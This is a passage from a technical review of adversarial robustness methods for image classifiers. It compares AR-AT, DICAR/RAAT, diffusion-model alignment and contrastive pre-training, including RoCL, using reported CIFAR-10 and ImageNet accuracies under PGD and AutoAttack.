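Two groups compared these methods with ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the PGD column is for a ten-step attack.

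| Training | Clean (Waseda and colleagues) | AutoAttack (Waseda and colleagues) | Clean (Wang and colleagues) | PGD (Wang and colleagues) | AutoAttack (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8 | 42.4 | 82.9 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| TRADES | 81.3 | 48.5 | 79.7 | 52.1 | 47.6 |
| MART | 82.2 | 47.8 | 77.9 | 53.6 | 46.7 |

In the first comparison, the penalties seem to add five or six points of robust accuracy. In the second, TRADES adds about one and MART adds nothing. Most of the disagreement comes from the adversarial training baseline, which scored 4.3 points higher in the second comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy from each run, which may be part of the reason. A gain over adversarial training is hard to interpret without knowing how well tuned that baseline was.

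The second comparison shows little improvement because both penalties lowered the boundary error but raised the natural error. The boundary error was 36.2% with adversarial training, 32.1% with TRADES and 31.2% with MART, so both penalties moved the boundary away from correctly classified images, as intended. But the natural error rose by 3.3 points with TRADES and 5.0 with MART, which cancelled most of the benefit for TRADES and all of it for MART.

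PGD also overstates MART's gain over adversarial training. The 1.8-point lead MART has under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger test. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) raises the problem of overestimated robustness for TRADES too.

### Gradient conflict

Waseda and colleagues asked why a penalty should cost accuracy, and began with a deliberately simple loss:

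$$a\,\ell(f(x'),y)+b\,\ell(f(x),y)+\gamma\,D(z,z')$$

The first two terms are classification losses on the attacked and clean images. In the third, $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of the clean and attacked images in the last layer before the classifier, and $D$ is the cosine distance between them.

Each term has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, and training moves the weights against the sum of these gradients. Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small step against one gradient then raises the other loss. Waseda and colleagues found that the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses were on average almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.06, and that they conflicted for more than 40% of the parameters. The conflict persisted with more images in each training step, so it was not just noise from small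 samples.

They then split the penalty in two. Writing $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ for an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing gradients,

$$\nabla D(z',z)=\nabla D(z',\mathrm{sg}(z))+\nabla D(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z).$$

The first part repairs the attack's damage by moving the attacked representation towards the clean one, while the second corrupts the clean representation by moving it towards the attacked one. Suppose a feature that responds to whiskers has a value of 0.9 on a clean cat photograph and 0.3 after an attack. The first part raises the 0.3, but the second lowers the 0.9, which needed no correction.

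Training on the second part alone produced strong gradient conflict, while training on the first part alone raised the cosine similarity to 0.68. The proposed remedy, stop-gradient, keeps only the first part. It does not fully protect the clean representation, because the same weights compute both representations, so any update that moves one can also move the other.

### Why stop-gradient was not enough

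Stop-gradient on its own lowered clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%, even though the gradients were now much better aligned. Waseda and colleagues traced the drop to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each feature using its mean and spread over the images in the current training batch.

Attacked images produce different feature statistics from clean ones. If both pass through the same normalisation layers, those layers estimate a mean and spread for the mixture, which suit neither type of image. Stop-gradient aggravates this mismatch because it removes half of the penalty, which lets clean and attacked representations drift further apart.

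Their method, AR-AT, therefore uses separate batch normalisation. During training, clean images pass through one set of normalisation layers and attacked images through another, while all other weights are shared. At test time every image goes through the set for attacked images, so the user does not need to know whether an image has been attacked. The table shows how each change affected ResNet-18 and a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses.

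| Penalty | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | Similarity | WideResNet clean | WideResNet AutoAttack | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 | 86.25 | 41.17 | 0.03 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 | 86.60 | 42.04 | 0.31 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 | 87.13 | 47.31 | 0.01 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 | 88.27 | 47.98 | 0.23 |

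Separate normalisation accounts for most of the added robustness. On the larger network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points while the gradient similarity stayed near zero. Adding stop-gradient afterwards raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one more point on that network and by 1.3 points on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, adding stop-gradient to a ResNet-18 that already had separate normalisation raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 22.45% to 22.25%. Gradient conflict therefore seems to explain lost clean accuracy better than lost robustness.

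The network's robustness depends heavily on its normalisation layers. In a further test, Waseda and colleagues switched the finished network to the normalisation layers for clean images and left every other weight unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

### The predictor and the finished method

The last main component of AR-AT is a predictor, a small two-layer network that predicts the clean representation from the attacked representation $z'$. The penalty compares the clean representation with the predictor's output instead of with $z'$. Attacked representations change from step to step as the attack adapts to the network, and the predictor can absorb some of this variation, so the main network's weights fluctuate less. The attacked representation also no longer has to equal the clean one, as long as the clean one can be predicted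 from it.

With stop-gradient and separate normalisation in place, adding the predictor raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 85.5% to 86.3% and its accuracy under PGD from 51.5% to 52.4%. (Another table in the paper gives the clean accuracy as 87.2%.) Without stop-gradient, the predictor slightly lowered both accuracies.

The final method applies the penalty at several late layers and sets the weights of the two classification losses automatically. The weight $a$ on attacked images equals the network's clean training accuracy in the previous pass through the data, and the weight $b$ on clean images is $1-a$, so training shifts towards attacked images as clean accuracy rises.

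On ResNet-18, AR-AT reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.3% and 48.5% for TRADES. Its natural error was 6.6 points lower than TRADES's, but its boundary error was 6.1 points higher, at 38.8%, because it classified many more clean images correctly but only slightly more under attack. On WideResNet-34-10, its clean accuracy was 6.6 points higher than TRADES's, but its AutoAttack accuracy was lower, at 50.8% compared with 51.8%. Averaging the weights during training raised AR-AT's AutoAttack accuracy to 54.0%, but TRADES was not trained with weight averaging in that comparison.

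AR-AT is useful to someone who wants the robustness of TRADES with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, but the evidence that it makes networks harder to attack is much weaker.

### Outputs or representations, layers and weight

To compare the two kinds of penalty, Waseda and colleagues applied stop-gradient and separate normalisation to TRADES, whose penalty is on outputs, and added a classification loss on attacked images. Clean accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.6%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 48.6%. AR-AT, whose penalty is on representations, was 2.2 points more accurate on clean images and 0.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack. The modified TRADES was most robust without separate normalisation, with 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 80.9% on clean images. Separate normalisation therefore did not help robustness with a penalty on outputs, although it was the remedy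 that helped robustness most with a penalty on representations.

The choice of layers to penalise has little effect on accuracy under PGD, as long as they are late in the network. On ResNet-18, penalising only the final representation gave 51.8% accuracy under PGD and 86.3% clean accuracy, while penalising every activation in the last stage gave 52.1% and 87.9%. In the larger network, also penalising an earlier stage lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.5% to 50.7%.

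The best weight was $\gamma=30$ for ResNet-18 and $\gamma=100$ for WideResNet-34-10. Raising the weight on ResNet-18 from 30 to 120 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2 points.

High invariance is also a poor sign of robustness. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations in each trained network, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The naive penalty produced the highest similarity, 0.9985, but separated the classes less clearly than AR-AT did. MART had a lower similarity than ordinary adversarial training (0.939 versus 0.942) but was 5.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack in the same experiments.

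The separate-normalisation remedy may not carry over to Transformers, the architecture behind many recent image models, because they use a different kind of normalisation. Waseda and colleagues leave this question open.

### DICAR: letting the representation move

Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier needs to keep its label the same for perturbations within the budget, but that its internal representation should still change with the input. Formally, if an attack moves the input by $\Delta$, then moving the input by a fraction $\mu$ of $\Delta$ should move the representation at every layer by the same fraction of the shift that the full attack causes. They call this goal robust alignment.

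DICAR, an invariance penalty, works in four steps. The training program makes two random views of an image with the usual crops and flips. It attacks each view separately, then blends the two attacked views into one image, for instance with 30% of one and 70% of the other. Finally, it penalises the difference between the network's prediction for this image and a blend, in the same proportions, of the network's predictions for the two clean views. The penalty applies only to images that the network currently classifies correctly.

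DICAR is closer to the older penalties than this argument suggests. If the two views were identical, and so were their attacks, blending would have no effect and the penalty would compare a clean prediction with an attacked one, as TRADES does. A network with a constant output would also satisfy the penalty perfectly.

The supporting theorem also has a gap. Wang and colleagues describe DICAR as a regulariser on derivatives of all orders, but their formula starts at the second derivative and holds in the limit where the perturbation budget shrinks to zero. In that limit, the penalty discourages curvature but not steep slopes, so a linear function would incur no penalty, however large its Lipschitz constant.

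The complete method, RAAT, also varies the strength of the training attack from image to image. Wang and colleagues call an image a boundary sample if the network classifies it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget succeeds. They found that varying the attack strength on these images hardly affected the network's robustness, while a moderate attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. RAAT therefore attacks boundary samples with a tenth of the budget and all other correctly classified images with the full budget.

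On ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than adversarial training. Cons-AT, an earlier method that penalises differences between the predictions for two attacked views without blending, reached 83.4% and 47.7%. RAAT's 0.2-point lead over Cons-AT under AutoAttack is no larger than the variation between training runs. Under ten-step PGD, RAAT's lead over adversarial training was 2.7 points, so the benefit is again larger under the weaker attack.

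Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.7% to 51.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. These figures are for DICAR and the weaker attack on boundary samples combined, though the ablation found that each improves both kinds of accuracy. The results support a real but small benefit of about one point. They do not establish that letting the representation move causes it, because RAAT never directly enforces the proportional movement in its definition.

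### Alignment with a diffusion model

All the penalties so far compare the network with itself, so the target changes as the network learns and can become uninformative. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) takes the target from a separate network, a diffusion model, which is an image generator that learns by removing noise from corrupted pictures. Other researchers had already used diffusion models to produce extra images for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also use the model's internal representations.

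For each training image, they add a little noise to the clean version, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the representation in a middle layer. The classifier processes the attacked version. A small projection network maps the classifier's representation into the diffusion model's space, and the loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(z'),\,h\big)$$

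Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $g$ is the projection network, $h$ is the diffusion representation and $\lambda$ is 1.2. Their experiments use the TRADES loss for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$. Because the diffusion model is frozen, minimising the penalty cannot degrade the target. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would also be penalised, since the targets differ from image to image. Waseda and colleagues had found a similar advantage in methods that take their target from a separate teacher network. They attribute this advantage to less gradient conflict and less mixing of statistics from clean and attacked images.

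The gains were largest where training data was scarce. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the alignment penalty. The ImageNet budget is 4/255.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6 → 89.2 | 55.3 → 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1 → 92.3 | 63.4 → 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4 → 93.2 | 67.3 → 67.9 |
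| CIFAR-10, vision Transformer | 50 million | 94.4 → 95.1 | 71.3 → 72.0 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.9 → 74.5 | 49.4 → 51.8 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4 → 76.3 | 54.3 → 56.4 |

With a million generated images, training the baseline for twice as long raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 64.0%, nearly matching the accuracy achieved with the penalty, though clean accuracy reached only 91.4%. Alignment added less training time, about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet.

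Without generated images, the natural error on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.6 points and the boundary error rose by 2.1, so the clean gain exceeds the robust one, as with AR-AT. The penalty also improved accuracy under attacks with a Euclidean budget, which training had not covered, from 62.3% to 66.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.0% to 44.7% for ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet. These results show no sign that the penalty increased robustness to one kind of pixel attack by reducing robustness to the other.

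Huang and colleagues attribute the alignment penalty's benefit to more varied representations. They found that adversarial training brings clean and attacked representations together but also makes the representations of different images less spread out. They measured this spread by counting the independent directions in the representation that a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Without generated images, the count was 14 after adversarial training and 42 with the alignment penalty. With generated images, the counts were 11 and 15, a much smaller difference, and the penalty also added less robustness.

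Noise alone does not explain the effect. Huang and colleagues trained an encoder of the same design to classify noisy images, and used it as the target in place of the diffusion model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.6%, below the 63.4% of the baseline with no alignment penalty. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator not trained specifically on CIFAR-10, gave 63.6%, a much smaller gain than using the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

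Huang and colleagues also tried three widely used encoders as targets on ImageNet: DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, which was trained contrastively on images and captions. With all three, training collapsed within the first few epochs, even when they cut the penalty weight from 1.2 to 0.1. They suggest that these encoders' representations are not stable enough under small input changes for an attacked image to match them. The same DINOv3 encoder still worked well as a starting point for adversarial training.

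## What contrastive pre-training gives without adversarial examples

Contrastive pre-training needs neither labels nor an attack at every training step, so it can use large collections of images with a moderate amount of compute. A user can then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representations, which is called linear probing. Two research groups have asked whether such a classifier withstands pixel attacks better than an ordinary supervised one, and reached opposite conclusions.

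### The contrastive loss

SimCLR, the method in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), is a standard example of contrastive pre-training. It makes two views of each image with random crops, colour distortion and blur. A small extra network called the projection head maps each view's representation to a vector, and the loss compares these vectors by cosine similarity.

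Take one view as the anchor. It forms a positive pair with the other view of the same image and negative pairs with the views of other images. Write $s^+$ for the similarity of the positive pair and $s_1^-,\dots,s_M^-$ for the similarities of the $M$ negative pairs. The loss for this anchor is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. Most researchers call this loss InfoNCE. The SimCLR paper calls its version NT-Xent, but *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that recent work usually treats the two as the same.

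The fraction is the probability of choosing the correct partner for the anchor from the whole group, so InfoNCE is cross-entropy loss applied to a matching task. Suppose the temperature is 0.5, the positive similarity is 0.9, and three negatives have similarities of 0.1, 0 and −0.2. The exponentials are 6.05 for the positive and 1.22, 1.00 and 0.67 for the negatives. The probability of a correct match is 6.05/8.94, or 0.68, and the loss is $-\ln 0.68\approx0.39$.

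If an attacker alters the second view so that the positive similarity falls to 0.2, its exponential drops to 1.49, the probability of a correct match drops to 0.34, and the loss rises to about 1.08. SimCLR trains only on random changes, which may never lower the similarity this much.

The temperature determines how unevenly the loss pushes negatives away. The push on each negative is proportional to the exponential of its similarity to the anchor divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the three negatives receive 42%, 35% and 23% of the total push. At 0.1, the most similar negative receives 71%, so a low temperature concentrates training on the images hardest to tell from the anchor. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that encoders trained without normalisation and a suitable temperature do better at the matching task, but linear classifiers trained on their representations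 do worse. Performance on the matching task therefore does not reliably predict even clean accuracy.

### Alignment and uniformity

Expanding the logarithm separates the loss into two terms:

$$\ell=-\frac{s^+}{\tau}+\log\Big(e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{s_i^-/\tau}\Big)$$

Before the attack, these terms are −1.80 and 2.19 in the example. The first falls as the two views of an image move closer together. With many negatives, the second depends mainly on how close the anchor is to other images, and it falls as the anchor moves away from them.

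Wang and Isola analysed these two effects in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together, and uniformity means that the images spread evenly over the sphere. They proved that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, minimising the contrastive loss amounts to optimising both properties. Uniformity prevents collapse to a single point, but it does not depend on class.

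Two encoders with the same low contrastive loss may also separate the classes differently. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised model in which a few hidden factors generate every image. If a second view of an image can vary all of those factors, the best encoder preserves the distances between their values. Real augmentations leave some factors unchanged. For example, cropping cannot turn a cat into a dog. An encoder that distorts the distances can then reach a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them, and the choice of architecture has more influence on the result.

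### False negatives and the supervised contrastive loss

Suppose the batch in the example also contains a photograph of another cat, whose similarity to the anchor is 0.8. Without labels, the training program treats it as a negative. This false negative raises the loss from 0.39 to 0.83 and receives 63% of the total push, because it looks so much like the anchor. In a balanced dataset, about one negative in ten is false with ten classes, and about one in 1,000 with 1,000 classes.

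Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues removed the problem for labelled data in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Their loss, as *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes it, treats every item with the anchor's label as a positive:

$$\ell_{\text{sup}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

$P$ is the set of other items with the same label as the anchor, $A$ is the set of all other items in the batch, and $s_j$ is the similarity between item $j$ and the anchor. In the example, moving the second cat slightly closer to the anchor lowers this loss but raises the loss used without labels.

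The two losses are still closely related. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) starts from a supervised objective that compares each image with a prototype of its class. Approximating that objective with only unlabelled images and augmentations gives a loss close to InfoNCE. False negatives are one case where the approximation is poor.

### The case for greater fragility

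Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that false negatives make contrastive encoders easier to attack. Pushing every image away from every other, including those of the same class, spreads each class over a large part of the sphere. Many images then lie close to another class, so a small shift in the representation can carry them across the decision boundary. Supervised contrastive training keeps each class in a compact region and leaves more space between classes.

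To test this, they compared average distances between CIFAR-10 images. Images from different classes were 1.98 times as far apart as images from the same class after supervised contrastive training, but only 1.19 times as far apart after contrastive training without labels. They then attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

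| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with labels | 95.4 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
| Contrastive with labels | 95.5 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| Contrastive without labels | 92.7 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The comparison is fairly clean, because all the networks were ResNet-50s (50-layer residual networks) trained for 1,000 passes through the data with nearly the same augmentations, and the results are averages over five runs. The network trained without labels had the lowest accuracy in all six attack settings on both datasets.

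The CIFAR-100 results fit the proposed explanation less well. Supervised contrastive training did worse than cross-entropy in five of the six settings, although its advantage was supposed to come from compact classes. However, the gap between the two contrastive methods under AutoAttack shrank from 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.2 on CIFAR-100. False negatives would produce that pattern, because they make up only about 1% of negatives when there are 100 classes. But all three networks also had less accuracy to lose on CIFAR-100, which may account for part of the change.

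Gupta and colleagues also infer distances in pixel space from distances in representation space. They justify this by assuming that deep classifiers are typically smooth, but the ratio of class distances does not measure the encoder's steepness $L$.

They found the same weakness in video. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, a contrastive method called TCLR reached 75.5% clean accuracy, compared with 59.4% for supervised training. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, TCLR's accuracy fell to 4.0%, while the supervised model's fell to 12.6%. Lower clean accuracy therefore cannot be the general reason contrastive models are fragile.

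SimCLR was also more sensitive than the supervised model to mild noise, blur and similar corruptions on ImageNet, with an average drop in accuracy that was 33% larger. Changes in brightness and contrast were among the few exceptions, because SimCLR's training augmentations include both.

### What happened when false negatives were removed

If false negatives cause the fragility, removing them should reduce it. Without labels, the training program has to estimate which negatives are false. Gupta and colleagues' method, Adaptive False Negative Cancellation, drops a negative from the loss when its similarity to the anchor exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99, because similarities mean little early in training, and falls to 0.7 as the representation improves.

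On CIFAR-10, this raised SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing a little over half of the gap to supervised contrastive training. A fixed threshold of 0.9 gave 17.4% under attack. Clean accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.5%. The abstract's figure of up to 68% comes from a different attack and measures relative losses of accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues re-implemented two earlier methods for removing false negatives. These methods reached 94.9% and 95.1% clean accuracy, higher than the adaptive method, but only 14.7% and 15.1% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy suggests that they removed many false negatives, yet they recovered little of the lost robustness. The adaptive method clearly helps on this dataset, but its benefit may not come entirely from removing false negatives.

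### The opposite ranking on ImageNet

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares a supervised ResNet-50 with seven ResNet-50s pre-trained without labels, under 34 attacks on ImageNet. Eighteen of the attacks compute a separate change for each image, and the other sixteen compute a universal perturbation, a single change designed to fool the classifier on many images.

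Their main measure is the relative drop, the share of a model's clean accuracy that it loses under attack, averaged over the attacks. MoCoV3, a later version of MoCo, had the smallest overall drop. The table gives clean accuracy and relative drops in per cent for six of the eight encoders.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal attacks | Drop, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
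| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 54 | 36 | 46 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 56 | 39 | 48 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 61 | 44 | 53 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 64 | 44 | 55 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 63 | 50 | 57 |

MoCoV3 and SimCLR use InfoNCE with negative pairs. BYOL and DINO train an encoder to match the output of another copy of itself, without negative pairs. SwAV assigns images to clusters of equal size, which also spreads out their representations.

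Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one. Overall, five of the seven self-supervised encoders were more robust, DINO tied with the supervised model, and SwAV did worse. Under per-image attacks alone, SimCLR, DINO and SwAV all had larger drops than the supervised model. Gupta and colleagues had earlier found the same for SimCLR.

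MoCoV3, which uses negative pairs, was the most robust model, while DINO, which does not, had the largest drop under per-image attacks. But the figures are strong evidence that negative pairs alone do not explain robustness, because the three versions of MoCo share the same basic loss and their overall drops were 71%, 52% and 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a nonlinear projection head in the second version and a further prediction head in the third. They suggest that MoCoV3's slowly updated second encoder also helps, but the first version had one too and was the least robust of the three. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one component because these are released models that differ in several ways.

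### Why the two rankings differ

The groups' results agree closely when they apply the same simple attack to the same encoder. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every colour value once, by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 encoders under FGSM and 40-step PGD.

| Encoder and source | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
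|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Gupta and colleagues | 38.2 | 28.2 | 0.7 |
| Supervised, Çağatan and colleagues | 38.8 | 35.4 | 0.3 |
| SimCLR, Gupta and colleagues | 24.3 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| SimCLR, Çağatan and colleagues | 24.3 | 26.8 | 0.2 |
| BYOL, Gupta and colleagues | 39.4 | 32.6 | 1.9 |
| BYOL, Çağatan and colleagues | 39.4 | 39.8 | 0.5 |
| MoCoV3, Çağatan and colleagues | 42.7 | 42.6 | 0.8 |

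In both sets of results, BYOL is slightly more robust than the supervised model under FGSM, and SimCLR is much less robust. The choice of encoders explains much of the dispute. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCoV3 only as a vision Transformer, where it did far worse than a supervised Transformer, so they never tested the encoder that Çağatan and colleagues ranked highest. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCoV3's overall drop was larger as a Transformer of the same size (51%) than as a ResNet-50 (46%), but they had no supervised Transformer for comparison.

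The PGD results differ more. At a budget of 0.25/255, Çağatan and colleagues' PGD left SimCLR more accurate than a single FGSM step did, and going from 20 to 40 steps slightly raised the accuracy of all eight encoders. More steps should do at least as much damage, so the attack was probably badly tuned for such a small budget, perhaps because its steps were too large. Gupta and colleagues' PGD did much more damage and left a wider gap between SimCLR and the supervised model. They also ran AutoAttack, which is not among the 34 attacks.

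The average also gives every attack the same weight as PGD, although a real attacker would choose whichever attack worked. One attack that changes a single pixel left the supervised model with 73% accuracy, while another that searches for the smallest successful change left every encoder with 0%. Nearly half of the attacks are universal, meaning that the attacker must prepare one change in advance for many images. This is a realistic threat, but a weaker one than PGD. Universal attacks account for much of MoCoV3's advantage. Its drop was 14 points smaller than the supervised model's under universal attacks and 5 points smaller under per-image ones.

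Ranking models by relative drop can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy under attack. The supervised model was more accurate under attack than SimCLR, averaging 34.5% compared with 32.1%, because its clean accuracy was higher. But it lost a larger share of that clean accuracy, 55% compared with SimCLR's 53%. MoCoV3 beat the supervised model on both measures, averaging 40.5% under attack.

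### Stable features and poorly separated classes

Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, found that contrastive features withstand adversarial changes better than supervised features but separate the classes less well, which limits the robustness of the whole classifier. This result could resolve part of the dispute. In terms of the earlier bound, contrastive training would lower both the steepness $L$ and the margin $m$ in representation space, so the ratio $m/L$ could rise or fall depending on the encoder and the task.

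In a related measurement, Çağatan and colleagues divided the average movement of the class scores by the average movement of the representation under an FGSM attack on ImageNet. The ratio was 3.0 for the supervised encoder and between 7.7 and 17.4 for the self-supervised ones. A classifier that must separate closely spaced classes has to magnify small differences, so it also magnifies an attacker's changes. The measurement only weakly supports this explanation, because the ratio also depends on the scale of each encoder's representations.

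They also repeated the comparison of distances between and within classes, using linear classifiers and fine-tuned encoders on CIFAR-10, and found no meaningful correlation between the distances and robustness. Gupta and colleagues had compared only two training methods, so their ratios of 1.19 and 1.98 could not establish a general relationship. However, the later test used encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, so it does not rule out an effect when pre-training uses CIFAR-10 itself.

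### Fine-tuning and other tasks

Çağatan and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders largely kept their advantage on other classification datasets when the encoders were frozen. An encoder's overall drop on ImageNet closely predicted its drop on these datasets (rank correlation 0.93). But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder kept the most accuracy under a weak FGSM attack, which again resembles Gupta and colleagues' result.

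Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between supervised and self-supervised encoders. It also reduced the average drop from 60% to 49% under per-image attacks and from 49% to 43% under universal ones. After fine-tuning, the drop on ImageNet no longer predicted robustness to per-image attacks such as PGD (correlation 0.12), but it still predicted robustness to universal attacks (0.88).

The choice of pre-training mattered less for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On the Pascal VOC dataset, with frozen encoders, every model lost 73% to 78% of its score. For detecting people in photographs, MoCoV3 and the supervised model both lost 79%, and SimCLR lost 85%. On COCO, a larger detection dataset, the supervised model still lost more than MoCoV3, 67% compared with 56%.

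### A ranking of weak models

Both groups mostly rank classifiers that a modest attack defeats. In Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet results, every ResNet-50, including the supervised one, fell below 2% accuracy under PGD at 1/255. All eight ResNet-50s in Çağatan and colleagues' comparison were at or below 1.5% at the same budget. Differences between the encoders appear mainly at a quarter of that budget or under attacks weaker than PGD.

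Transformers were a partial exception in Gupta and colleagues' tests. The supervised transformer kept 27.5% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, compared with 14.1% for DINO and 2.4% for MoCoV3. The researchers do not attribute this to the architecture, because others have found that differences in training can explain such gaps.

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack for models contrastively pre-trained without adversarial examples, whether or not pre-training used labels. Contrastive methods that include adversarial examples in training reached about 40% accuracy under the same AutoAttack test.

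## Contrastive pre-training on adversarial examples

To make a contrastive encoder more robust, researchers can train it on adversarial examples during pre-training. The usual attack needs labels because it raises the loss on the correct class. In 2020, two groups avoided the need for labels by attacking the encoder's ability to match views of the same image. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each colour value changed by at most 8/255.

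### Attacking an image without its label

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced a method called RoCL. Like SimCLR, RoCL makes two random views of an image. It then runs seven steps of PGD on the first view to raise the contrastive loss, which moves that view away from the second and towards views of other images. Finally, it trains the encoder to match the attacked view to its own image.

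In the earlier worked example, lowering the similarity of the positive pair from 0.9 to 0.2 raised the loss from 0.39 to 1.08. If the attack also raises the similarity of the closest negative from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss reaches 1.37.

The loss used to generate the attacks strongly affects robustness. Training against attacks on the contrastive loss gave 40.3% accuracy under PGD, while training against attacks that only lowered the cosine similarity to the partner gave 9.3%. Negatives cannot explain this gap, because training against attacks on the squared distance to the partner, which also uses no negatives, gave 40.1%.

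RoCL's training loss, as written, lets a good match with one positive make up for a bad match with the other, because it adds the exponentials for the partner and the attacked view in the numerator. If the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to its clean partner and 0.2 to the attacked view, with the original three negatives, the loss is 0.32, lower than the 0.39 without any attacked view. The loss also pulls on the attacked view only a quarter as hard as on the partner, which already matches well. A second term contrasts the attacked view with the partner alone, but its weight is only 1/256.

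Kim and colleagues tested the encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on clean images. RoCL had 40.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.6% for SimCLR, 44.5% for supervised adversarial training and 48.0% for TRADES. Training the classifier on attacked images instead raised RoCL's accuracy to 47.7%, and Kim and colleagues concluded that RoCL was comparable to supervised methods.

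Stronger attacks overturned that conclusion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, reported that a RoCL encoder had 39.5% accuracy under PGD but only 23.4% under AutoAttack. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, measured 26.1% for RoCL and 46.2% for supervised adversarial training.

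The original RoCL results already gave reason to doubt its measured robustness. When the Euclidean limit on perturbations doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, accuracy under attack fell by 13 points for supervised adversarial training but by less than 3 for RoCL. Kim and colleagues took this as better robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but PGD may have stalled before finding inputs that fool RoCL.

### The ACL algorithm

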